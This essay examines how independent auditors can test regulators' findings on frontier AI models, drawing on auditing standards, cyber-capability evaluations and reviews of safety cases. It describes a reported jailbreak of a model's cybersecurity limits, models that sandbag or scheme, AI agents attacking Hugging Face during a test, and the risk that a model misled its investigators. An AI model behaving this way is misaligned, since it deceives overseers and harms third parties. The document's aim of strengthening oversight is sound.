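The White House also has a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework is confidential and that neither the government nor the companies have to release results. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents about it, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive". A safety case could truthfully state that the government had reviewed a model, but an auditor would still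 not know which tests the government ran or how the model performed.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that a US official confirmed the directive. The government was concerned about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that affected Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity work. Anthropic wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It understood the method to be asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It reviewed a report that it believed lay behind the directive and concluded that other companies' models could do the same. Anthropic nevertheless disabled both models for all its customers, and restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

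Anthropic deferred to the regulator's authority by obeying the order, but it disputed the finding behind it. An auditor reviewing Fable 5 that month could similarly have recorded that the directive bound the developer while treating the jailbreak claim as unverified. It could then have tested the claim on Fable 5 and rival models, because even the verbal description was specific enough to try. Anthropic's own comparison was useful evidence, but the company wanted the order lifted.

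The Commerce Department may have had good evidence that it could not share, for instance about people already using the method. But an auditor can't give weight to evidence that merely might exist, so when a regulator withholds its reasoning, the auditor usually shouldn't defer to it on the grounds that it knows more. The case against deferring is weaker when the regulator withholds only test questions or raw data and explains the rest, because the auditor can still judge how the regulator reached its finding.

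A regulator's silence does not justify an adverse inference, because the regulator isn't the party under audit and may have legal duties of confidentiality. The auditor should treat an unexplained finding as unsupported, but not as false.

Auditors should also treat a regulator's unexplained warnings and reassurances differently. A warning gives the auditor a lead that may take only a few days to follow up, but a reassurance is of little use. A safety case has to show that the system is safe, and nobody can inspect this part of the evidence.

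### What an auditor can see at each assurance level

An auditor's ability to check a regulator's finding independently depends on its access to the model. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) match the confidence of an audit's conclusions to the auditor's access.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, used from outside, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Abilities that take sophisticated work to draw out; deliberate concealment |
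| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; unredacted safety cases; staff across several teams | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights; training data; any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
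| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers; facilities, inspected at short notice | Evasion methods that the designers of the checks did not know about |

In January 2026 the paper recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It described even AAL-3 as very difficult at best. It roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more.

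An AAL-1 auditor is poorly placed to contradict a regulator that had deeper access. In one of the paper's examples of an AAL-1 conclusion, the auditor found no evidence in three weeks that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. If a regulator that had worked with the weights concluded that the system could, the auditor's result would be only weak evidence against that conclusion. Finding an ability would be much stronger evidence. If an AAL-1 auditor got the model in the running example to break into the simulated network even once without human help, the words "cannot break in" would be wrong, however much more the institute had seen.

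At AAL-2 the auditor can use the model's internals to look for sandbagging, which would address part of the problem of test detection. It can also develop a statistical signature of the model to confirm that the released version is the one it examined. If the institute recorded a signature of the model it tested, the auditor could use the same technique to measure how much the new version differs from the old one.

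The four levels describe what a company opens to its auditor, and none gives the auditor a right to see a government's tests. According to the paper, AAL-4 audits would probably need government involvement, partly so that auditors could see national security information, and some auditors might need security clearances. Until such arrangements exist, an auditor with excellent access to the model may still know very little about an official test of it.

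### Reading the Commission's file under Article 8

EU law does let some outsiders read a regulator's evidence. Article 8 of the European Commission's 2026 implementing regulation covers access to the file, meaning the documents the Commission has gathered in a case against a provider. Once the Commission has sent the provider its preliminary findings, the provider can ask for every document they mention, with business secrets redacted. This access is for the provider's benefit, since it needs the evidence to answer the findings properly.

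The provider gives the Commission a limited list of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may read all the documents on the file without redactions, on terms that the Commission sets. They must not be the provider's employees, and they may not pass on what they read to anyone who has not signed the terms, including the provider. The Commission may require them to read some documents at its own offices. In exceptional cases it can withhold or partly redact a document if disclosure would do more harm to whoever supplied it than good to the provider's defence.

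The regulation does not mention auditors, but an audit firm could probably qualify as a technical expert if the provider engaged it for the case. Article 8 allows the experts to use the documents only in the proceedings in question, or in related cases under the AI Act. That excludes an audit for Illinois or a general review of a safety case, so the firm could read the logs behind a Commission finding but not mention them in its report. It would also be helping to defend a company whose safety claims it was supposed to check. The provider would do better to hire a separate firm for the case.

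Even the named experts have no right to see internal documents or correspondence of the Commission, the scientific panel, the AI Board (which represents the member states) or national authorities. If members of the panel disagreed about whether a model could break into networks, the experts would have no right to read the exchange. They could check the evidence on the file but not how officials reasoned from it to the finding. The regulation also does not say whether an evaluation counts as an internal panel document when a panel member carries it out as the Commission's appointed expert.

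The right to access the file also starts only when the Commission sends preliminary findings, so nobody gains it if the Commission tests a model and finds nothing wrong. A developer would be especially keen to quote that result in a safety case, but an auditor would have no legal way to see the evidence for it. In his comments on the draft, Uuk asked the Commission to publish redacted summaries of its evaluations, but the final regulation does not require this.

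### Deference to audit

A rule that rewards openness might persuade official bodies to disclose more. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes one for American courts reviewing agencies that use AI in their own decisions, for example to help decide disability claims. Judges can't evaluate the model, and Caputo thinks they shouldn't simply trust the agency's expertise. Under his rule, which he calls "deference to audit", they would ask whether the agency had the model properly audited.

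Caputo writes that an agency earns deference by "demonstrating verification" rather than by claiming expertise. The agency would keep a dossier for each AI system, recording what the system does, its data, its measured performance, attempts to make it fail, later changes and the officials responsible. It would also need independent verification that it had met auditing standards. A court would then presume that the technical parts of the agency's decision were reasonable. A claimant could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed, but not by arguing in general terms that AI is untrustworthy.

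Caputo does not apply this principle to findings about developers' models, but it carries over fairly well. An institute that wanted auditors to rely on its break-in test would give them the model version, the prompts and tools, the reason for the one-hour limit, the logs, any check of whether the model detected the test, and a note of what it left out and why. Auditors would then have to presume its measurements accurate unless they identified a fault. They would not have to presume this if the institute supplied only its conclusion.

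However, the presumption should be narrower for an auditor than for a court. In Caputo's account, judges review only the dossier because they cannot assess the science, and he acknowledges that they cannot tell whether the documents are accurate. An auditor with its own testers can examine both the science and the documents' accuracy, so its presumption should cover the count of 200 failures but not the institute's conclusion from it.

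Caputo also wants an agency to update the dossier and give notice when a change to its AI system significantly alters the system's results, its reasoning or its effects on particular groups. A similar trigger would suit official findings. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that each audit finding state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold. The institute's finding could then lose its presumption when the developer released a version with much stronger coding ability, without anyone having to prove the finding wrong.

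Under Caputo's rule, an agency has a strong reason to open its work to audit because it wants its decisions to survive in court. A testing institute faces no legal consequence if an auditor ignores its finding, so it has less reason to open its work, although it may care about its influence.

The other difficulty is that the institute may have promised the developer confidentiality. Caputo would handle companies' trade secrets through protective orders, in which a court lets the other side's experts see confidential material and restricts who else can. An institute and an auditor have no judge to issue one, but the developer could solve much of the problem by consenting to the disclosure. If the developer cites the institute's finding in its safety case but refuses consent, the auditor has good grounds to infer that the withheld material is unfavorable.

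Caputo suggests that CAISSI could help to check other agencies' AI systems. If auditors applied the principle strictly, though, they would give little deference to the centre's own findings about developers' models as long as it neither publishes its assessments nor shares them with auditors.

### Whether disclosure spoils the test

The main objection to making findings checkable is that a test loses its value once developers, or their models, have seen it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI to measure how much a model helps with work that could serve both useful and harmful purposes. Scale's Max Fenkell said that models learn widely distributed tests and "overfit" to them, so Scale has kept the data from them. Test awareness strengthens the objection,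 because a model that has read about a test in training may recognise it and change its behaviour. Publishing a break-in test could also help attackers.

The objection is sound for test questions, logs of successful attacks and anything else a model could learn from. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the number of runs, the time limit, the model version or the scoring rules. Scale has said that experts wrote the DualChem questions and that evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. It has also reported that the roughly 30 models it tested were generally about 50 per cent accurate, and the best about 67 per cent. Anyone can use these figures to judge roughly how demanding the test is, but not whether the individual questions are good.

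The institute could show its test questions to a few named auditors without publishing anything. Companies do something similar in mergers, where a "clean team" reads a rival's secrets in an isolated environment and stays out of decisions that the secrets could influence. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors work in secure environments where the developer cannot watch the tests, and an institute could use the same arrangement for its own tests. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried software that protects both sides' secrets during an evaluation, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

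An auditor paid by the developer could still leak information, even unintentionally. The institute could reduce that risk by running the auditor's version of the test on its own machines and returning only the results and logs. It could also build a new network for the next model, which would make a leak matter less but cost money and make results harder to compare across models.

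## How an auditor can test a regulator's finding

An auditor with the institute's report, and perhaps its logs, must decide what to check and in what order. AI auditing has no settled procedure for this, but financial auditing does, because company accounts depend on work the auditor did not do, such as an actuary's estimate of what a pension fund owes or a government's inflation figure. The Illinois law's reference to generally accepted auditing standards may bring some of the financial auditing rules into AI audits. Elsewhere, auditors can choose to adopt them.

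### What financial auditors ask about other people's work

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes international auditing standards, and Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes the British versions. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025), or ISA 500, covers evidence in general. Its *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 620 (Revised November 2019)* (2019), or ISA 620, since updated as *ISA (UK) 620* (2025), covers experts whose work the auditor uses in fields such as engineering or property valuation. The *International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (Revised)* (2018), or ISAE 3000, from the International Federation of Accountants, covers assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information, and would come closest to covering a review of an AI safety case.

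ISA 620 requires the auditor to ask whether an expert has the competence, capability and objectivity for the job. Competence means expertise, and capability means having the conditions to use it, such as enough time and resources. An institute with excellent network testers could fall short on capability if the developer gave it access only a week before release. Bias, conflicts of interest and the influence of others can compromise objectivity.

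The auditor then checks whether the work's conclusions are reasonable and fit the other evidence, whether its methods and assumptions suit the purpose, and whether important source data are complete and accurate. The auditor also considers whether the work covers the right period and takes account of later events. In doing so, the auditor would notice that the institute used a model two months older than the one up for release. To make these checks, the auditor can read the expert's working papers, watch the expert work, repeat the calculations or ask another expert.

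The auditor may rely on the expert's conclusion if the expert's work is adequate. If it is not, the auditor can agree with the expert on further work or do more work itself. If the problem remains unresolved, the auditor may have to qualify its opinion.

Until 2026, ISA 620 and ISAE 3000 only implied that an auditor must not use an unsuitable expert. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2026) explains that the board added an explicit ban to both standards after commenters argued that a clear rule would make auditors' practice more consistent. The ban applies to periods or engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Auditors may still use safeguards to deal with threats to an expert's objectivity. The FRC's *Consultation on narrow scope amendments to ISA (UK) 620* (2026), which closed in July, sought views on revising the British versions of both standards.

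### Why a regulator is an outside source

Under the international standard ISA 500, a regulator is an external information source, a category the IAASB added in 2018 for bodies that supply information suitable for a broad range of users. The standard's examples include government organisations and central banks. A regulator is not the auditor's expert, because the auditor did not hire it, cannot agree the scope of its work with it and cannot require it to do more. One organisation cannot be both an external information source and an expert for the same piece of information.

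An auditor must still consider whether outside information is relevant and reliable. The FRC lists factors that may matter, including the source's legal mandate, track record and methods, any disclaimers, whether other information contradicts it, and whether the audited company can influence the information through its relationship with the source. When a credible public body is the only provider of a figure, the auditor may need to do little more than check the figure against the body's website.

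Official findings on AI models fit this category imperfectly, because an AI developer gives the institute the model and negotiates the terms of access, whereas a company cannot influence the national inflation rate. An organisation's role can also change under ISA 500. For example, an actuarial firm is an outside source when it publishes a mortality table for general use, but the company's own expert when it calculates that company's pension liabilities. By analogy, the institute is more like an outside source when it publishes a report on its own initiative, and more like the developer's expert when it runs a test at the developer's request for use in a safety case.

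The difference matters because the auditor has to examine a company's expert more closely, including the expert's competence and objectivity. Developers usually have some say in the access behind an official finding, so an AI auditor would do well to make these fuller checks in either case, and not only confirm that the developer quoted the institute correctly.

### The test in five steps

These standards suggest an order for checking official findings on AI, although no AI law or standard prescribes it. The cheaper checks come first, so that an auditor does not pay to rerun a test that examined the wrong model.

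The auditor starts by separating the finding's measurements, inferences and predictions from any judgement that a risk is acceptable. It notes who made that judgement and tests the rest.

Next, the auditor compares the model version, safeguards and test conditions behind the regulator's finding with those in the safety case. A mismatch can strengthen a finding of safety and weaken a finding of danger, or do the reverse.

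| Difference between the test and the release | Effect on "cannot break in" | Effect on "can break in" |
|---|---|---|
| The released version is better at writing code | Weaker | Little change |
| The testers stopped each run after an hour, but attackers can continue | Weaker | Stronger |
| Attackers will have better tools than the testers used | Weaker | Stronger |
| The testers switched off safety filters that the release will have | Stronger | Weaker |
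| The simulated network had no defenders | Stronger | Weaker for defended networks |

The auditor then checks the method and how hard the testers tried. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, describes a set of hacking tasks on which AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with that limit, and also solved the sixth on every attempt without it. AISI uses the limit to compare models over time and acknowledges that it understates what they can do. Such a result is good evidence of a trend but poor evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors set their own metrics instead of only validating the ones a company chose, and the advice also applies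 to official tests.

An auditor can also run the test on a model known to have the ability, which laboratories call a positive control. If a model that can finish long attacks also fails when the testers stop it after an hour, the one-hour test cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. A positive control takes only a few runs, and it may help an auditor judge the finding "cannot break in" more than another 200 runs on the model under review would.

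If the finding passes these checks, the auditor re-performs a sample of the work. ISA 500 uses "reperformance" for repeating a company's own procedures or controls, but an auditor can apply the idea to an official test too. The easiest way is to score existing logs again. If the institute had wrongly scored 10 of its 200 runs, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 81 per cent of the time. If it had wrongly scored only two, the sample would probably miss both. A single success that the institute missed would disprove "cannot break in", so for a finding like this the auditor should check all 200 logs, with software if necessary.

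A few new runs under the original conditions show whether the auditor's set-up reproduces the institute's results. The auditor should spend the rest of its budget on the mismatches it has already found, which in the running example means longer runs on the newer version. If the results disagree, ISA 500 requires the auditor to work out what further checks would resolve the conflict, so the auditor should not simply prefer its own numbers.

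The last step is to accept the finding, revise it or mark it as unverifiable, and the auditor can treat different parts of one finding differently. It might accept the count of 200 failures, revise "cannot break in" to "did not break in within an hour", and mark a statement about defended networks as unverifiable because nobody tested a defended network. "Unverifiable" corresponds to what financial auditors call a limitation on scope, when they lack a basis for judging information and cannot get the evidence another way. The safety case then cannot rely on that part of the finding.

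Under ISA 620, a financial auditor giving a clean opinion normally may not mention an expert's work in its report. If it has to mention the work, it must state that doing so does not reduce its own responsibility. An AI auditor should still name the institute, so that readers don't count its finding twice, and should include the same statement.

### A worked example: three in ten and six in ten

AISI has built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where the model's goal is to steal protected data from an internal database. The full attack takes 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes steps that include stealing passwords, moving from one machine to another and working out how unfamiliar software operates. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

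AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that an early version of this Anthropic model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had finished it in 6 of 10. A safety case for the newer version might quote only the April result and conclude that the model completes such attacks less than a third of the time.

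AISI did not infer "less than a third of the time" from its measured count of 3 in 10. It concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. The measurement was also made on the wrong version of the model, so the auditor could reject the safety case's claim at the second step.

The test could overstate or understate the model's success in a real attack. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the attack was easier than one on a well-protected company. AISI wrote that it could not say whether the model would succeed against such a company. But each run was limited to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving as it approached that limit. An attacker who used more tokens might succeed more than 3 times in 10.

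Ten runs are also too few to support the claim of "less than a third", even for the early version. The exact 95 per cent interval for 3 successes in 10 runs is about 7 to 65 per cent, so the result is consistent with a model that succeeds nearly two-thirds of the time. The interval for 6 successes in 10 runs is about 26 to 88 per cent.

These intervals overlap, so it is hard to tell whether the newer version is better at this attack. Fisher's exact test, a standard way of comparing two small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.37, which means that if both versions were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37 per cent of the time. An auditor should not write that the model's success rate doubled between April and May.

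The auditor also should not write that nothing changed, because even if the true rates were 30 and 60 per cent, ten runs of each version would give a statistically significant difference only about one time in eight. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the auditor would need about 42 runs of each version. Comparing the two versions on one network would therefore take 84 runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

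An auditor might be able to answer the question with less work by reading the logs, which record how far each attempt got. In April the model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16. An attempt that stops at step 30 is more worrying than one that stops at step 5, but a count of finished attacks includes neither.

The newer version also did better on a second AISI network, "Cooling Tower", completing it in 3 of 10 attempts after the early version could not complete it. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change AISI's estimates. In April the early version had got stuck on ordinary office computers, not on the industrial equipment the test focuses on. AISI therefore warned against treating the failure as proof that the model was bad at attacking such equipment. A developer that quoted the April failure as reassurance would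 have ignored that warning.

ISA 500 suggests comparing outside information with another independent source. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* compiles the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It includes the sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's release caused no catastrophe. AISI's own results fit the first point, because GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. The absence of a catastrophe is evidence about what attackers have done so far and does not show that AISI's measurement was wrong. An auditor using a compilation like this also has to set aside the entries that come from AISI.

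For the released version, the auditor could reasonably accept 6 in 10 as a measurement after checking in the logs that data really left the database. It would replace "less than a third of the time" with a statement that the model can complete the attack on an undefended network, but that its success rate is very uncertain after ten runs. It would mark any claim about defended networks as unverifiable from these results.

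If the auditor ran the early version ten more times and it never finished, that would not refute AISI's finding. A model with a true success rate of 7 per cent, the bottom of the April interval, would fail all ten runs about half the time. AISI's three successes, if genuine, would still show that the model could finish.

### What a clean result is worth

The opposite case, in which a model never succeeds, is harder. The auditor wants to know how likely it is that the model has the dangerous ability and the test missed it. The auditor can calculate this with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability with new evidence, if they can estimate three numbers. The numbers in this example are invented.

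Before any test, the auditor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model like this one has the ability. The institute's test catches 80 per cent of models that have the ability and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those that don't. Among 1,000 such models, 200 would have the ability. The test would catch 160 of them and miss 40. It would also flag 40 of the 800 harmless models and clear the other 760. A total of 800 models would therefore get a clean result, and 40 of those, or 5 per cent, would be dangerous. The formula gives the same answer:

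(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.80 = 5 per cent

| Evidence | Chance that the model has the ability |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 20% |
| One clean result | 5% |
| Two clean results from independent tests | 1.1% |
| Two clean results from tests with the same blind spots | 5% |
| One clean result from a test that catches only 50% | 11.6% |
| One positive result | 80% |

The value of a second clean result depends on how much the second test differs from the first. If the tests are independent, the second misses 8 of the 40 dangerous models that passed the first and clears 722 of the 760 harmless ones, so a model that passes both has a 1.1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the second test gives the same answer as the first on every model, the auditor learns nothing and the chance stays at 5 per cent. Real pairs of tests probably fall in between. If half of the 40 missed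 models exploit a weakness that both tests share, the chance is about 3.2 per cent.

An auditor that borrows the institute's network and scripts can find a miscount or a faulty set-up, but its test will have the same time limit, tools and simulated company as the original. An auditor that wants a second opinion on a clean result should change something that might affect the result, such as the tools, the time limit or the people writing the prompts.

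The catch rate matters as much as independence. If the test catches only half of dangerous models, it misses 100 of the 200, and a clean result leaves an 11.6 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. Nobody knows the catch rate of most AI safety tests, although positive controls give a rough idea of it. The starting estimate is also a matter of judgement. An auditor that started at 50 per cent instead of 20 would still estimate about 17 per cent after one clean result from the better test. Auditors should therefore try several plausible values for both, and be wary of reporting "5 per cent" as if it were measured.

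### Why safety and danger need different checks

In the invented example, a positive result is wrong one time in five and a clean result one time in twenty. Even the clean result is far too uncertain to support a safety case by itself. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets a limit of one in ten million per year for the worst accidents. With a one-in-twenty chance that the model has a dangerous ability, the case would have to rely heavily on safeguards and other evidence.

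A positive result is also easier to check than a clean one. If the log shows that the model broke in, the auditor can read how it did so, make sure that no human helped, and rule out a faulty network or a leaked password. The main remaining doubt is then whether the model could do the same on real networks. A clean result contains no break-in to inspect, so the auditor has to work out whether one might have happened under other conditions.

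Financial auditors have long dealt with the same problem. ISA 500 uses the example of money that a company owes its suppliers. To find out whether the company has overstated its debts, the auditor can test the debts on its books. Those tests won't reveal debts the company has left out, so the auditor must look for them elsewhere, for instance in later payments and unpaid invoices. An auditor can trace a finding of danger to its source, like a debt on the books, but the worry with a finding of safety is that the record omits something.

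If the finding is that a model can break in, the auditor should concentrate on the logs, the scoring and whether the test setup matched the released safeguards. If the finding is that it cannot, the auditor should spend most of its effort on longer runs, better tools, positive controls and signs that the model held back. Repeating a safety test under identical conditions mostly checks the institute's record-keeping.

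The auditor also needs different grounds for departing from each finding. One plausible condition that nobody tested is enough reason to narrow a finding of "cannot break in". To set aside a finding of "can break in", the auditor should have to identify a specific mistake, such as a scoring error. Failing to reproduce the success in a few runs is not enough.

Findings of danger still deserve a real check, because they can be wrong and an error may harm the developer. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic disabled two models over a warning that it disputed. When the ability is rare, most alarms may be false. If only 5 per cent of models had it, the same test would flag more models without the ability than with it. An auditor that accepts every warning to be safe is deferring as blindly as one that accepts every reassurance.

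### What an outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case found

There is little evidence so far on what outside reviewers add in AI. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most detailed cases. The reviewers assessed a developer's claims, not a regulator's, but they also had to judge whether test results support a conclusion about what a model can't do.

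Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

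Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Each read it alone and noted concerns before the group discussed them. They then checked the argument's logic and scope, worked out for themselves how the model could cause harm, weighed the test evidence, and wrote three counter-cases arguing that the safety case was inadequate. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end.

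Some of the most basic problems concerned scope. The case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. It did not specify whether the "model" included its tools, memory and safeguards. It covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether the company had used the case in deciding whether to release the model or had written it as research.

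The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Neither required concealment. CrowdStrike is the stronger example because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents, so they show that a single bad change can get past ordinary controls, but they don't show how often a scheming model would manage to make one.

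Barrett and colleagues judged that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. An auditor would likewise separate a measurement from an inference. The reviewers also noted that the company had not ruled out sandbagging and that its stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. As in the Bayes example, two tests that share a weakness would provide less evidence than they seem to.

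The team considered using numerical likelihoods but decided not to report them because the numbers would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two members who weighed the evidence found that the exercise helped their thinking but that its outputs were not directly useful. An auditor applying Bayes' rule to a real finding would probably have a similar experience.

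The review narrowed the conclusions a reader could draw from the safety case. Its main text doesn't report that Google DeepMind revised the case or changed any decision about the model, so it offers little evidence that outside review makes models safer. The paper also doesn't compare its method with a simpler review. One of its co-authors, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop the method, which the team judged successful. The reviewers were fair to the company, though, praising it for publishing its argument and tests and attributing the gaps to the state of the field.

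The reviewers' most useful advice for auditors is that a team should do its own analysis of how harm could happen before reading the developer's, and then compare the two. An auditor could do the same with an official finding by writing down, before opening the institute's report, how long a convincing break-in test would run and what tools it would use. This guards against what Dotan calls avoidance deference.

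Some of the review's methods need adjusting for a regulator's finding. The review team tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's tendency to confirm its own claims. A government institute does not sell the model and may be no more inclined to clear it than to condemn it, so an auditor should look for errors in both directions. The review also took four person-months to produce one round of comments on one published argument, without access to the model's internals. A safety case may cite a dozen official findings, so an auditor may not have time to review each one this way.

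## Limits on review and how to settle disagreements

When an auditor cannot check every official finding, who pays it and who licenses it may influence which ones it checks. The developer usually pays, which gives the auditor a reason to soften findings of danger. If the state grants the auditor's licence, the auditor also has a reason to repeat what the state's testers concluded.

Auditors face pressure to please the client and to defer to the regulator. These pressures conflict when the regulator's finding is bad for the developer. When the finding is favourable, such as "cannot break in", both push the auditor to accept it. Nobody close to the audit then gains from examining the finding closely, so the audit rules have to require that examination.

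### The developer's money and the state's licence

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reported. METR had felt this pressure that summer. In July, during a hacking test, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, work at its offices for six days to find out what the agents had done.

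According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. They worried that a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and they acknowledge that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI set the scope, could redact any non-public information, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version.

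TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI was the investigation's subject, its funder and the supplier of its main tool. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' messages, although a version of that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

Free credits are a weaker inducement than fees, because METR can spend them only on its work. But an evaluator may not be able to do that work without them. METR (2026) disclosed that an intruder had spent three weeks using up about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free. METR did not notice, partly because its normal use was so heavy.

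A developer can also limit what an auditor hears. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October, and that two of them say it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, saying they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell an auditor less.

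There is less evidence about pressure from the state, because licensing schemes are new. Connecticut created a pilot only this spring, under which the state may approve up to five IVOs, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The FRONTIER Act would create a conflict of interest, because the Commerce Department would license IVOs and also houses the American testing institute whose findings they might dispute. California's November report recommends that the state revoke the licences of auditors who lack independence or technical expertise. Those grounds are sensible, but an official annoyed by an auditor's dissent could apply them too broadly.

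Auditors face political attacks too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. An evaluator in that position may find it safer to agree with the government.

### Credit rating agencies and the proposed remedies

The policy analyst Keller Scholl compares IVOs with the agencies that rated packages of loans before the 2008 financial crisis in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Banks paid for the ratings, and a bank that disliked one could go to a more compliant agency. The government had certified the agencies, but the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened a firm's survival.

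The comparison fits favourable official findings well, but unfavourable ones less well. When the official finding is favourable, a developer whose auditor insists on longer break-in runs can hire a less demanding firm the next year. Outsiders can compare an audit with an official warning and ask why the two differ.

Supporters of licensed auditors reply that governments know less about AI than the companies do and cannot update fixed rules fast enough. Under their proposals, the state sets the safety outcomes it wants, private firms compete to check whether developers achieve them, and the state withdraws the licence of a firm whose clients fall short. In a version by the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, the private firms could penalise developers. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, argues that licensing auditors in this way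 could "insulate the facts" from politics. Scholl answers that the facts about vaccine safety have not kept vaccines out of politics. The threat of losing a licence also works only if the state notices a bad audit before an accident happens, which it may not do when accidents are rare.

Clearer rules on conflicts of interest would help. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the White House accord does not define independence. She wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships before they start an audit and to accept outside checks on the quality of their work. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from such rules. Disclosure would also tell readers about a conflict without removing it.

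Other proposals would change who chooses or pays the auditor. California's report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to developers. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to handle accreditation and funding. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed.

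AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risked their own capital on their assessments of a developer. The Institute for Law & AI points to car insurers, which pay for safety training and driving monitors because safer customers cost them less. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such controls. An insurer's loss also stops at the policy limit, so it has little reason to care how far the damage from a catastrophe exceeds that limit.

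| Arrangement | Developer's influence on the auditor | State's influence on the auditor | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires a licensed firm | Strong | Moderate, through the licence | Developers can shop for a lenient firm |
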